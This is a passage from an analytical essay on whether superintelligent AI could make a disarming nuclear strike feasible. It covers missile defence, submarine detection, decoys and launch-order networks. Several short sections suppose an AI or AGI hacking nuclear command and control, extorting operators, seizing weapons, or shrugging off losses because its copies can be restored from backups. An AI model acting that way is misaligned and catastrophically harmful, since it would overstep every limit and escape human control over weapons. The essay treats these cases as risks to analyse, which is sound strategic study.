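Uncertainty about whether a disarming strike would be complete protects the defender less from threats than from attack, because the defender may also doubt its own ability to retaliate. Pimpale suggests that a leading state might build its disarming forces in the open and hope that its rival gives way without a fight. The rival's leaders would then have to decide how far to trust the weapons they expected to survive. By Wu's account, China's leaders gained confidence in their retaliatory force only in the mid-1980s, about ten years after American and Soviet observers had begun to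 credit China with one. They took longer because for years few Chinese missile units could launch without outside technicians. Wu thinks this gap helped to keep the peace, since each side overestimated the other and held back, but a similar gap could also help a leading state that was bluffing.

### Missile defence as a backstop

In the arithmetic so far, every surviving submarine is a disaster for the attacker, but the attacker might shoot down the submarine's missiles. Lieber and Press (2006) argued in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* that critics of American missile defence had overlooked its value after an American first strike. A modest shield that Russia or China could easily overwhelm with a full salvo might still stop the few warheads they had left. Pimpale thinks missile defence would make a disarming strike viable.

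Suppose one submarine survives with 100 warheads and the defences have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one. On average, ten would land. The chance that none would is about one in 38,000. The defences would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of stopping each warhead to have a 95.5 per cent chance of stopping all 100.

Today's systems fall far short of that. The United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If misses were independent, the defender would have to fire ten interceptors at every warhead to reach the required reliability, or 1,000 in all, before allowing for decoys. But Pimpale expects AI to cut costs so far that a superpower could afford thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

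Even with 100,000 orbiting interceptors, most would be in the wrong place at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile reliably. At that ratio, 100,000 could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area. That is more than any one submarine carries, so such a shield might work as a backstop. But the post adds that a modern missile with a faster boost would require many times as many interceptors, and the shield might then stop only a few.

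Leaky defences reduce the damage from retaliation, which is the *D* in the formula, but hardly change the chance of suffering some. If a shield halved the damage from 1,000 to 500, the threshold would fall from about 95.5 per cent to about 92 per cent. If it cut the damage to 100, the threshold would be 75 per cent. Stopping 90 of 100 warheads would probably not cut the damage by nine-tenths, because a retaliating state might aim several warheads at each of the largest cities, and one is enough to ruin a city. The size of the reduction is therefore part of the same dispute over damage limitation that divides American policy from most academic opinion.

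A defender can also deliver its weapons by other routes. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles, and Fearon links it to Russian worries about American missile defence. He also suggests that a state facing a near-perfect shield might smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance. Missile interceptors could not stop a bomb already inside the country, and an attacker would need to know that it had dealt with both the torpedoes and the smuggled devices.

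Missile defence is still the most serious answer to the completeness argument. With a shield, an attacker no longer has to destroy every weapon in its first strike, and it can test its interceptors against its own missiles, whereas it can't test a disarming strike. The argument still holds if several warheads would get through the shield, or if leaders doubt that the shield would stop a real salvo. The argument would be much weaker against a state that had both a very thorough strike and a cheap, dense and well-tested shield.

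### Whether simulation could supply the confidence

Analysts have already calculated that a disarming strike might work. A secret American study in 1983 found, under what Pimpale calls generous assumptions, that the new and highly accurate MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. In 2006 Lieber and Press published a computer model of a surprise American attack on Russia, whose submarines then spent most of their time in port and whose early-warning radars had a gap facing the Pacific. They used the standard unclassified formulas and allowed for inaccurate and unreliable weapons. The simulated attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. It still destroyed all of Russia's strategic forces when they assumed that American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate, or only 70 per cent reliable, or that Russian silos were 50 per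 cent harder.

Lieber and Press cautioned that a real strike would involve many uncertainties and that its success could not be guaranteed. Wu accuses them of leaving uncertainty out by assuming that American intelligence was perfect. In their published article, Lieber and Press varied how well the weapons worked, but not whether the United States had lost track of a Russian submarine at sea, which is the kind of mistake that would matter most.

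A superintelligent planner could do better than a model of that sort by running millions of simulated attacks, searching for the assumptions most likely to be wrong, and designing peacetime experiments to check them. Fearon accepts that AGI might improve such models, but thinks it would be very hard to tell whether the new forecasts were better or badly misleading. Running a simulation more times reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a false assumption that every run shares, such as that the attacker can tell decoys from real targets.

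A leader who couldn't check the AI's forecast might still trust it because of the AI's record on other problems. An AI that had correctly predicted the performance of hundreds of new weapons and factories would deserve a good deal of trust. As a rough guide to the evidence the threshold requires, a statistician would want about 65 successes in a row to be 95 per cent sure that a method fails less than 4.5 per cent of the time. No state could have carried out 65 disarming strikes, so the leader would have to decide whether successes on other problems count. Forecasting a strike differs from forecasting a factory's output because a nuclear rival would be doing its best to deceive the AI.

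On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty. The system would need to have overcome every Chinese countermeasure, she says, and the president would still have to stake the country on its being right. Today's president would surely hesitate, but one who had relied on such systems for years, and had seen them prove right against the advice of generals, might hesitate much less. The point about testing is therefore strongest when superintelligence is new to leaders, and it weakens as the systems build a record of success. If Edward Geist is right that some of the necessary calculations are impossible for any computer, doubt about the strike would remain even after a long record of success.

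### Attackers who accept great losses

Every threshold above 90 per cent so far depends on assuming a leader who regards failure as several times as bad as victory is good. Pimpale lists the attacker's willingness to accept retaliation among the main limits on a disarming strike, and suggests that authoritarian governments and countries already at war might be readier to lose a city or two. Fearon notes that strategists have argued since the nuclear age began about how far to plan for crazy or highly risk-tolerant leaders, and he recommends making second-strike forces harder to destroy.

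In the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, one commenter imagined an AI indifferent to losing 99 per cent of its own side. The commenter reasoned that an AI's hardware can be spread over many places and that its destroyed copies, unlike dead people, can be restored from backups after the war. The post's author replied that decisive strategic advantages vary in size. An actor that cares mainly about the distant future, can rebuild itself easily or tolerates risk would find a strike attractive with only a small military lead.

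For such an AI, retaliation no longer counts as failure. If nothing its enemy could do would harm it, *D* is zero, and the threshold with the earlier values falls to 50 per cent. The completeness argument, as sceptics usually put it, therefore fails for such an attacker. But the commenter also required that the other side be completely destroyed, so that the surviving 1 per cent can rebuild without opposition. If the rival has its own AI with scattered backups, the attacker has to find every copy that could rebuild. A copy may be stored on a disk in a vault, which is much easier to hide than a submarine.

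Anyone who raises this objection also has to explain how the AI came to control the decision to launch. As long as human leaders give the launch orders, deterrence depends on what they themselves would lose, and few of them could expect to be restored from a backup. The danger is greater if leaders hand over launch authority or a misaligned AI seizes control of the weapons. Deterrence would then depend on whether the AI's opponents could threaten something it valued.

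## Limits that greater intelligence does not remove

A leader's doubts about a disarming strike could fade as an AI built up a record of success. Some sceptics therefore look for obstacles that would remain however capable the attacker's AI became. They point to the physics of detecting submarines, choices made at random, and calculations too large for any computer. These obstacles are real, but they all depend on assumptions that an attacker might get round without breaking any law of nature.

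### AGI Calvinball

James Fearon, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, uses an imaginary exchange to show why the debate needs such limits. He calls it "AGI Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. First, AGI breaks into a country's nuclear command and control and disables it or takes it over. The country responds by rigorously air-gapping the system (cutting its connections to outside networks). AGI then gets across the gap by brainwashing or extorting the system's operators, or even the country's leaders. Fearon isn't sure what anyone could do about that, but he also doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five worst problems. Next, AGI invents a perfect missile shield, so the country smuggles bombs into the attacker's territory. AGI then detects every smuggling attempt, which Fearon says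 "would really be something".

If a writer may assume any capability that physics allows, there are endless threats and no way to protect against them. Fearon thinks the only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on AGI, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. Anyone who recommends a less drastic policy, such as Aschenbrenner's race, has to accept that AGI would have limits and say roughly what they are.

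Setting aside unanswerable threats is a sensible rule for a policy debate, but it doesn't make them unlikely. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten (2025) describes a chimp that climbs a tree and feels safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. None of these breaks a law of physics, but the chimp wrongly assumed that a pursuer would have to climb. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) likewise argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI is more likely to find a way to invalidate the assumptions behind a computing limit than to break the limit itself.

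### Sound in the sea

Seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation, so radar, which works well against aircraft and ships, is of little use against a submerged submarine. Sound travels much further, but Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that only low-frequency sound covers significant distances, and the ocean distorts it. Temperature, depth and the seabed all change its path. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites measurements near China's Hainan Island in which a small change in direction changed the sound loss by 20 to 30 decibels, a hundredfold to thousandfold difference in intensity.

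A navy can listen for a submarine's own noise, which is passive sonar, or send out pulses and listen for echoes, which is active sonar. Active sonar works even against a silent boat, but the boat can usually hear the pulses from much further away than the sonar can detect the boat. Passive sonar gives no such warning, but the submarine's noise has to stand out from the background. In the simplest case, where sound spreads evenly in all directions, the greatest distance at which a listener can detect a submarine is

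*r* = √(*S* / *kN*),

where *S* is the strength of the submarine's noise, *N* is the background noise and *k* is how far the signal must stand out. A boat that becomes 100 times quieter cuts the range to a tenth. A hundredfold rise in background noise does the same, and Stefanick reports that noise in the deep central South China Sea can vary that much between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, shipping has recently been raising the noise about tenfold per decade. By this formula, that would cut the range by about two-thirds. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming seas are also shortening detection ranges in most of the areas it examined.

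AI can lower *k* because better software picks out fainter signals. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Eli Sanchez examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually. This is partly because software can't replace a longer recording or a larger array of microphones. With a simple detector that adds up sound energy, doubling the range takes about 16 times as much listening time, and the submarine moves during that time.

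Stefanick reproduces a Chinese naval study of how far away American equipment could hear Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific.

| Passive sonar | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

These figures describe the limits of one sensor, but an attacker could install many. If each sensor could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away, about 250,000 sensors would cover 20 million square kilometres of ocean with no overlap. No navy could install that many today, but a country with the robot factories that Aschenbrenner describes perhaps could. Asia Times reports on a technique that could turn ordinary undersea internet cables into vibration sensors, so some hardware may already be in place. The attacker would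 then be limited less by physics than by cost and the difficulty of keeping its sensors working in waters where, as Winter-Levy points out, a rival could sabotage them.

A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance. Present instruments detect it from about 1 kilometre. Some people claim that quantum magnetometers can detect it from 6 kilometres, which would take 216 times the sensitivity. Asia Times suggests that they could in theory reach tens of kilometres, and 30 kilometres would take 27,000 times the sensitivity. Stefanick replies that such a sensitive instrument would be very easy to fool with a decoy.

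Submarines are also hard to detect from satellites. Lidar, which fires laser pulses into the water, doesn't work through clouds, and these cover 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Radar works through clouds and might detect the faint pattern that a submarine's wake makes on the surface. But the chance of detection drops sharply when the wind is strong or when the submarine is slow and deep, which is how a captain trying to hide will operate it.

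These limits do not guarantee that submarines will stay hidden. Stefanick accepts that a steel vessel about 170 metres long inevitably disturbs the ocean, even at a few knots. The traces are weak and the sea is full of similar ones, so a new way of telling them apart could make submarines much easier to find.

### From a contact to a target

Even a good sensor has to come near the submarine. If a searcher with a limited field of view could sweep the whole area once in time *T*, and the submarine moves about at random, the chance of having found it after time *t* is roughly

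*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*).

A search would be certain to find a stationary boat by time *T*. A moving boat may enter water that the searcher has already covered, so finding it with 95 per cent probability takes about 3*T*, and 99 per cent takes about 4.6*T*. The probability never reaches 100 per cent. Greater intelligence doesn't change the shape of this probability curve, but more searchers or longer-range sensors reduce *T*. A search that takes a month with 100 underwater drones would take about seven hours with 10,000.

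The attacker must then keep track of what it finds. An hour after the last contact, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 270 square kilometres. After ten hours, that area grows to about 27,000 square kilometres.

False alarms make tracking harder, because a sensor sensitive enough to catch a faint submarine will also react to noise. Suppose a network divides the ocean into 200,000 cells, catches 99 per cent of submarines and raises a false alarm in one empty cell in 10,000. With ten submarines at sea, a single sweep would give about ten real contacts and 20 false ones. Checking each contact with a second, independent sensor of the same quality would remove nearly all the false ones, but requiring both sensors to agree would lower the chance of catching all ten submarines from about 90 per cent to 82 per cent. The attacker might do better to skip the second check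 and strike all 30 locations. False alarms therefore protect submarines mainly when they create more contacts than the attacker can strike.

Large numbers of false alarms can also make tracking fail. Software links successive contacts into tracks, and false contacts can form plausible tracks of submarines that don't exist. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that, above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can become unstable and lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. Analysis can't recover information that the sensors didn't collect. The threshold differs between systems, however, and an attacker with better sensors could stay below it.

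An attacker that knows where a submarine starts can skip most of the search. During the Cold War, American attack submarines followed Soviet missile submarines out of port. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the navy could count the Soviet boats and knew exactly where they were, in port or at sea. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China. Passive sonar gives only a direction, so the pursuer must be quieter than its target and able to outmanoeuvre it, and the newest Russian boats may be nearly as quiet as American ones. Russia and China also keep their missile submarines in protected waters near home. That gives an attacker a smaller area to search, but the two countries can use ships, aircraft and seabed sensors to hunt the attacker's submarines there.

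Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are "likely to be reliable second-strike nuclear forces" for the next 20 years and beyond. He argues that many things can go wrong in searching and tracking, and that both sides will improve their sensors in parallel, which a navy can install and maintain more easily near its own coast than near a distant enemy's. The argument about searching and tracking would still have some force against a superintelligence, but the argument about sensors would not if one country got superintelligence well before the other. A 20-year forecast also means less if AI does decades of research in a few years.

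Sanchez also thinks a threat to submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. But Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?*, a study from the Australian National University, warn that the task of evading detection "may be insuperable". Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, write that a combination of new technologies could make it possible to track submarines, trucks and bombers persistently, but that the same technologies might help those forces survive.

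### Private coin flips

An attacker that loses sight of a weapon may try to predict where it will go, but the defender can prevent this by choosing the weapon's movements at random. Fearon's example is a general who picks a line of attack by flipping coins in private. AGI could in principle use classical mechanics to predict how a coin will land, but it would need detailed information about the toss, which it doesn't have. It therefore can't anticipate the general's choice, at least until the order goes out.

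A submarine captain could do the same by choosing one of four courses at random every six hours, which gives 256 possible sequences in a day. Without new observations, a superintelligence would guess the right sequence no more often than anyone else, once in 256 attempts on average. This limit is mathematical, and it holds as long as the choice really is random and stays secret. People who try to be unpredictable without a random method fall into habits, which an AI could learn from years of patrols. Fearon accepts that an AI able to turn a country's generals against it could get round the coin flip too, but thinks that such a power would create problems far beyond the military.

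Randomness also provides less concealment than one might expect from 256 possible sequences. Many of them end in nearly the same place, and at 5 knots all of them end within about 220 kilometres of the starting point. An attacker with sensors throughout that area does not need to predict which sequence was chosen. An attacker could also strike every possible location. If a missile truck picks one of ten shelters at random, the attacker can target all ten, so randomising increases the number of warheads needed from one to ten but does not make the attack impossible.

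Fearon applies the same reasoning to missile defence. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partway round the Earth in orbit before coming down can change course unpredictably, so an interceptor can't simply fly to a meeting point calculated in advance. But an interceptor that is fast and agile enough can still react to each turn, and better engineering might produce one.

Some events are unpredictable even though no one decides them at random. Fearon doubts that AGI could predict whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because too many small, invisible influences interact. Better information helps little when errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days. An attacker planning a disarming strike would be trying to predict how hundreds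 of enemy officers would behave in the strike's first few minutes.

### Calculations too large for any computer

Edward Geist makes the boldest claim of this kind in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that no AI could fuse sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. According to Fearon, Geist regards this as certain. The argument is that some problems combine too little information with too much complexity for any physically possible computer to solve, perhaps even a quantum computer.

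Matching sonar contacts to submarines shows how such a problem can arise. If each of five sweeps picks up ten contacts, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair the contacts in one sweep with those in the next, and about 1.7 × 10²⁶ ways to link all five sweeps. Large numbers alone don't make it intractable to work out which contacts belong to the same vessel, because a standard algorithm quickly finds the best match between two sweeps without trying every possibility. But judging a vessel's speed and course requires considering three or more sweeps together. The general problem is then "NP-hard", which means that no known method solves every case exactly without the work growing explosively as contacts are added.

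Several writers deny that results like this put practical limits on AI. *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that complexity theory mainly concerns fully general solutions to problems that grow without bound, whereas an AI has to solve specific problems of a particular size. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, adds that the pessimistic argument ignores extra resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes complexity among the limits on superintelligence, but notes that such limits often concern the worst case and that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computing. Air traffic control systems, for example, follow many aircraft at once without solving the general matching problem exactly.

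Geist's argument can be defended in two ways. First, aircraft normally cooperate with the system that tracks them, while a nuclear rival would try to make its forces as hard to track as possible, so difficult cases may be typical. Second, an approximation succeeds if it follows 95 per cent of aircraft correctly for a few seconds longer than it needs to, but losing track of a single submarine may cause a strike to fail.

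The size of the problem matters more than either reply suggests. Finding ten submarines in a few protected seas takes much less computation than tracking everything in the Pacific, and explosive growth in the computation adds little difficulty while there are few objects to track. The attacker also doesn't need the correct set of tracks if it has enough weapons to strike every plausible location. Intractability would protect the defender only if the sea held a great many ambiguous contacts, which is why Geist's case relies heavily on decoys.

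In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Geist and Alvin Moon look more broadly for limits on AGI, in both computational complexity and the laws of physics. They call it a preliminary framework in the subtitle, a more modest claim than the certainty Fearon attributes to the book. Elsewhere in his chapter, Fearon reports Geist as arguing only that the problem "may be" intractable. Fearon's own case against a disarming strike doesn't depend on intractability, but he does use the idea against missile defence. He thinks that as hypersonic and orbital weapons multiply, the defender's sensor-fusion problem "almost surely" becomes computationally impossible.

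Karadeniz (2025), in a review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, offers a different reading of Geist that is easier to defend. He traces the limits Geist describes to the problem of reasoning under uncertainty, which makes total awareness impossible. If a submarine and a cargo ship pass close together and the sensors record nothing that distinguishes them afterwards, even a computer with unlimited power can only guess which is which. Another sensor in the right place might help the attacker tell them apart, but a faster algorithm wouldn't.

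## How AI could help a defender hide its weapons and guarantee retaliation

Some sceptics think AI would strengthen nuclear deterrence because it helps people who hide weapons more than people who search for them. A submarine that passes close to a cargo ship may confuse an attacker's sensors by accident, and a defender can create the same confusion on purpose. A defender could also use AI to make better decoys, plan less predictable movements, steer weapons along new routes and guard the networks that carry launch orders. If it still doubted that its leaders could respond to an attack, it could arrange for retaliation without them. That might deter an attacker, but it would also make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

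### Fog-of-war machines

In *Military Deception* (2019), Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal of RAND argue that AI could help a defender keep its weapons hidden. A defender can record exactly how its own weapons look, sound and show up on radar, so it has plenty of good data for training an AI to imitate them. An attacker has to train its detection software on scarce, noisy data, some of which the defender may have planted. Military planners had long expected better information technology to favour the searcher. In the 1990s one American military leader promised that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface, but that period is over and submarines and missile trucks can still hide.

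The main example is the generative adversarial network, which pairs two AI programs. One produces fakes, the other tries to detect them, and each improves from the other's results. The method became famous for photographs of people who don't exist, but it could also fake the radar or heat signature of a missile launcher. Image generators now use other techniques, but that doesn't affect the argument.

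Besides copying real weapons, an army might use decoys, false radio traffic and carefully placed real equipment across a whole region, so that the attacker's sensors collected a great deal of data that neither analysts nor software could interpret. Geist and Blumenthal reproduce a similarly confusing AI-generated picture, which looks like a furnished room at first but contains no recognisable object. The defender could also add signs of forgery to its genuine signals, so that the attacker's software learned to dismiss real weapons as fakes. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a state might even alter its missile tests to corrupt the data that rivals collect from them to train their missile defences.

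Geist and Blumenthal call an automated planner of such tricks a "fog of war machine". According to Karadeniz, Geist's book uses the term for whole systems that combine deepfakes, signal spoofing and radar deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts the idea with the fear of Hendrycks and his co-authors that superintelligence could make a disarming strike possible.

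How much decoys help depends on how well the attacker can recognise them. Suppose a defender has 100 real launchers and 900 decoys. For a 90 per cent chance of not dismissing any real launcher as a fake, the attacker's software must wrongly dismiss no more than about one real launcher in 1,000. Software set to meet that standard will probably accept many decoys as real. If it accepts half of them, the attacker has about 550 targets to hit and needs hundreds of extra weapons. If it accepts only 1 per cent, the attacker has 109 targets. Disguising the real launchers as decoys could help the defender even more. If the disguise made the software dismiss one real launcher in 100, the chance that at least one escaped attack would rise from about 10 per cent to 63 per cent.

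The defender has better data on its own weapons, but it may not know what sensors the attacker uses. An instrument that measures weight through ground vibrations could expose a decoy that perfectly copies a launcher's shape, heat and radio signals. The attacker may also have better examples of the defender's weapons than Geist and Blumenthal assume, since China parades its launchers through Beijing, and Winter-Levy notes that their pictures, weights and speeds are easy to find.

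Deception has worked in war before. British planners in the Second World War approached it playfully, yet they persuaded Germany to expect the Allied invasion at the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy. Even so, commanders have often hesitated to spend effort on deception, because a trick that the enemy sees through is worse than none. And while a decoy may draw a warhead away from a real launcher, it doesn't protect a launcher that the attacker hits.

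### The cost of a decoy and the cost of the search

Stefanick suggests recording a real submarine and playing the sound on a loop, which may be the cheapest decoy at sea. Shallow water makes the recording harder to tell from a real submarine at long range, because it filters out high frequencies that might reveal the difference. Russia's Rubin design bureau has advertised a more elaborate decoy, an underwater drone called Surrogat, which it says imitates a submarine, lays a false trail and travels more than 1,400 kilometres on its battery. Stefanick could not establish whether the drone is in service.

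Drones that imitate missile submarines use up the attacker's time as well as its money. The United States had 50 attack submarines in late 2022, about half of them in the Pacific. If China sent out all six of its missile submarines with 44 convincing decoys, each American submarine in the Pacific would have two vessels to follow. To follow each vessel with its own submarine, the United States would need about 25 more nuclear-powered submarines, which would take many years to build and cost far more than 44 drones.

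Money is a better measure on land. An article on hunting mobile launchers in Breaking Defense, a military news site, describes LOCAAS, a cancelled American missile that would have cost about $75,000 in mass production. Its designers made it fully autonomous because they expected enemy jamming, and policymakers apparently became too nervous to go ahead with it. A $200,000 decoy truck would be a bad bargain against a missile at that price, provided the attacker could get the missile close enough to use it. The same truck would be very cheap protection if the attacker had to spend an intercontinental missile on each target.

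Decoys have their clearest cost advantage against missile defences. Winter-Levy says another decoy warhead is often much cheaper to build than another interceptor. Surveillance near home can be fairly cheap too. In 2017 Chinese state media reported a plan to spend more than 2 billion renminbi (about $300 million) over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Stefanick quotes the figure because such a network could help China protect its missile submarines from foreign ones.

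These figures favour the defender as long as attackers must use something scarce and expensive, such as a nuclear-powered submarine, to check each contact. The advantage would shift to the attacker if AI and robot factories made small hunting drones nearly as cheap as the decoys. The same factories could also make decoys, so the result would depend partly on whether the defender had good AI of its own.

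### Trucks, protected seas and lakes

An attacker that knows where a missile truck is must still hit it before it moves. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be 30 kilometres away by the time a missile with a 30-minute flight arrived. In open country it could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. Doubling its speed would quadruple that area, but on a single road it would only double the stretch that the attacker must hit. Nikita Lalwani adds that a defender could hang netting over its roads to make it harder to see which stretches are in use. Netting needs no advanced technology. Lalwani also says that a defender could attack satellites in a crisis and move its trucks through the gaps in coverage.

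A drone that stayed above a truck-mounted missile launcher would remove most of the uncertainty about its location. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official who directs Perry World House, accepts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that drones and AI together could allow nearly continuous tracking of mobile launchers. But he doubts that an attacker could track them all across a large country, pass their positions to its weapons and strike before they moved. He makes an exception for a true surprise attack. Camouflage netting and speed don't protect launchers parked in their garrisons, so a defender that relies on mobility has to keep some of them on the road in peacetime.

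Submarines can gain protection from the seas they patrol. Stefanick describes the contest in a protected sea as two searches going on at once. The intruder looks for the missile submarine while the defender's sensors listen for the intruder. If the intruder finds submarines at an average rate *a* and the sensors find intruders at an average rate *b*, the chance that the sensors succeed first is

*b* / (*a* + *b*).

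Suppose an intruder would take 30 days on average to find a missile submarine, and the defender's sensors would take 10 days to find the intruder. The defender then has a 75 per cent chance of detecting the intruder first. Doubling the number of sensors would cut their average time to five days and raise that chance to about 86 per cent. An intruder that gets behind a missile submarine can still be detected, because the submarine can lead it over the defender's sensors, a manoeuvre that CIA analysts called "delousing".

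A defender that detects an intruder may still be unable to stop it, though, and in peacetime could do little more than harass it. An attacker that sent thousands of small drones could also carry on after losing many of them. Attackers can use deception too. Stefanick cites an American think-tank study that recommends decoys, jamming and uncrewed vehicles to help American submarines fight their way into Russian and Chinese waters. Guarding those waters also ties down ships and aircraft that Russia and China could use elsewhere.

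Missile submarines might be safer in lakes, which an enemy navy can't enter. James Fearon, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, passes on Andrew Lim's suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could put its missile submarines in Lake Superior, Russia in Lake Baikal and China in Lake Qinghai.

But lakes are small enough to bombard. If a nuclear warhead could sink any submarine within 5 kilometres, covering all of Baikal would take about 400, nearly a quarter of America's deployed warheads. Lake Superior would take more than 1,000, which is more than China has. Qinghai would take fewer than 60, and at about 30 metres deep it would barely cover a missile submarine. Lake basing therefore looks plausible for the United States. It looks nearly useless for China, while a Russian force in Baikal looks possible to destroy, but only with a large share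 of America's deployed warheads.

### Weapons that wait near the target

A defender could also keep weapons outside its own territory, so that they don't have to survive an attack there. Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, could in theory wait for years off an enemy coast, although Horowitz notes a dispute over how close it is to deployment. Russia has built a large submarine, the *Belgorod*, to launch it. Fearon suggests that a state could hide such weapons on the seabed in advance, put others in remote orbits, or release underwater drones from merchant ships near a port. He compares smuggled nuclear devices to the drones that Ukraine secretly moved deep into Russia before attacking its airfields in 2025.

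These weapons do not have to arrive quickly. A torpedo that destroyed a port three days after a disarming strike would still punish the attacker. AI would let an underwater drone navigate, avoid ships and recognise problems without a crew.

The lack of a crew is also the main objection to these drones. A drone on the seabed must either keep in touch with its commanders, which may reveal its position, or act on instructions received months earlier. Horowitz warns that uncrewed nuclear weapons could end direct human control over nuclear use. He also notes a possible advantage, which is that a state with few nuclear weapons might put more trust in a drone that stays at sea for months than in a submarine that must keep returning to port. The United States considered the same choice for its B-21 bomber and kept the crew. General Robin Rand, who then headed Air Force Global Strike Command, explained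 in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop".

Hiding bombs in a rival's capital is also risky, because a government that found one would probably conclude that an attack had begun. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids placing them on the ocean floor more than 12 miles from shore. A state that feared for its survival might withdraw from both treaties, but this would warn its rivals, who could begin to search for the weapons.

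### Launch orders that get through

Surviving weapons deter only if an order can reach them. Goldstein and Salib think the old technology in nuclear arsenals helps because it gives hackers less to attack. The weapons aren't connected to any network, and missiles can fly with technology familiar to engineers in the 1950s.

Fearon would add much stricter air gaps and, for orders sent by radio, strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. If each code is random, secret and used once, no computer can work out the next one from the earlier ones. A superintelligence would have to steal the table or corrupt someone who had seen it. People can also carry malware across an air gap. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant with no internet connection, probably got in on a portable drive.

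An enemy can jam the radio or bomb the transmitter even if the codes are secure, so states build several routes for the same order. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that these routes use different frequencies and software. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, and the curve of the Earth limits how far away a radar can track an airborne command post. If an attack had a 90 per cent chance of cutting each of five independent links, at least one would still work about 41 per cent of the time, so a defender would want more links or better ones.

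A defender could use AI to find flaws in its command network before an enemy does. It can give its AI the complete software and wiring plans, while the attacker has to work from stolen fragments. But the defender must then repair the flaws across a large and complicated network. Winter-Levy regards it as an open question whether AI will favour cyberattack or cyberdefence overall. Fearon argues that either way, disabling a command network is temporary, so the attacker has to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before technicians restore contact.

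### Whether surveillance could outpace concealment

Even if all these measures would work, critics can argue that they would come too late. An attacker may need only new software, whereas the defender has to dig tunnels and build submarines. Winter-Levy says that the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. If a new AI system could suddenly make sense of that backlog, rivals might not know, and so might keep relying on camouflage netting that no longer hid their weapons.

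AI analysis seems a greater danger to missile trucks than to submarines. Satellites already photograph the roads and garrisons the trucks use, so better analysis alone might reveal a pattern in their movements. Finding submarines across a whole ocean would probably also take new sensors in the water, which a defender could notice and sabotage. Bradbury and colleagues fear that submarines may no longer be able to hide, but their argument relies on a combination of new detection technologies. Most of that equipment would have to be built and deployed before it could threaten a submarine fleet.

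Some countermeasures are quick. A government can order its trucks out of their garrisons within hours, and a navy can prepare a looped recording in an afternoon. Stefanick also expects new undersea technology to protect submarines sooner than it threatens them. But a defender has to know it needs to act, and it has no reason to if the progress in software is hidden.

Horowitz thinks it is far from clear that AI surveillance will defeat mobile missiles or submarines, partly because underwater drones are small, have little power and communicate poorly. But he acknowledges that this judgment depends on assumptions about algorithms, batteries and the speed of weapons, and that the danger would grow if progress were faster than most experts expect. His article deals only with AI built for specific tasks, so it offers little reassurance about a superintelligence that could also improve the batteries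 and drones.

A few well-hidden weapons may be enough to deter an attack, so a disarming strike could remain risky for years even if surveillance improves faster than concealment on average. But better surveillance might frighten the defender into relying on something more dangerous than concealment.

### Retaliation without surviving leaders

A state that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war can arrange in advance for other people or an automated system to retaliate.

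| Arrangement | What leads to retaliation | Who could still refuse | How it could cause an accidental war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated authority | Officers may fire if they lose contact with leaders | Each officer | An officer mistakes a broken link for an attack |
| British letter of last resort | A submarine commander concludes that the country is gone and opens the letter | The commander and crew | A long radio silence looks like destruction |
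| Soviet Perimetr | Signs of a nuclear attack, followed by silence from the General Staff | Officers who receive launch authority | A false alarm coincides with a communications failure |
| Launch unless cancelled | A cancelling code fails to arrive on time | Nobody, once the time runs out | A fault or jamming blocks the code |

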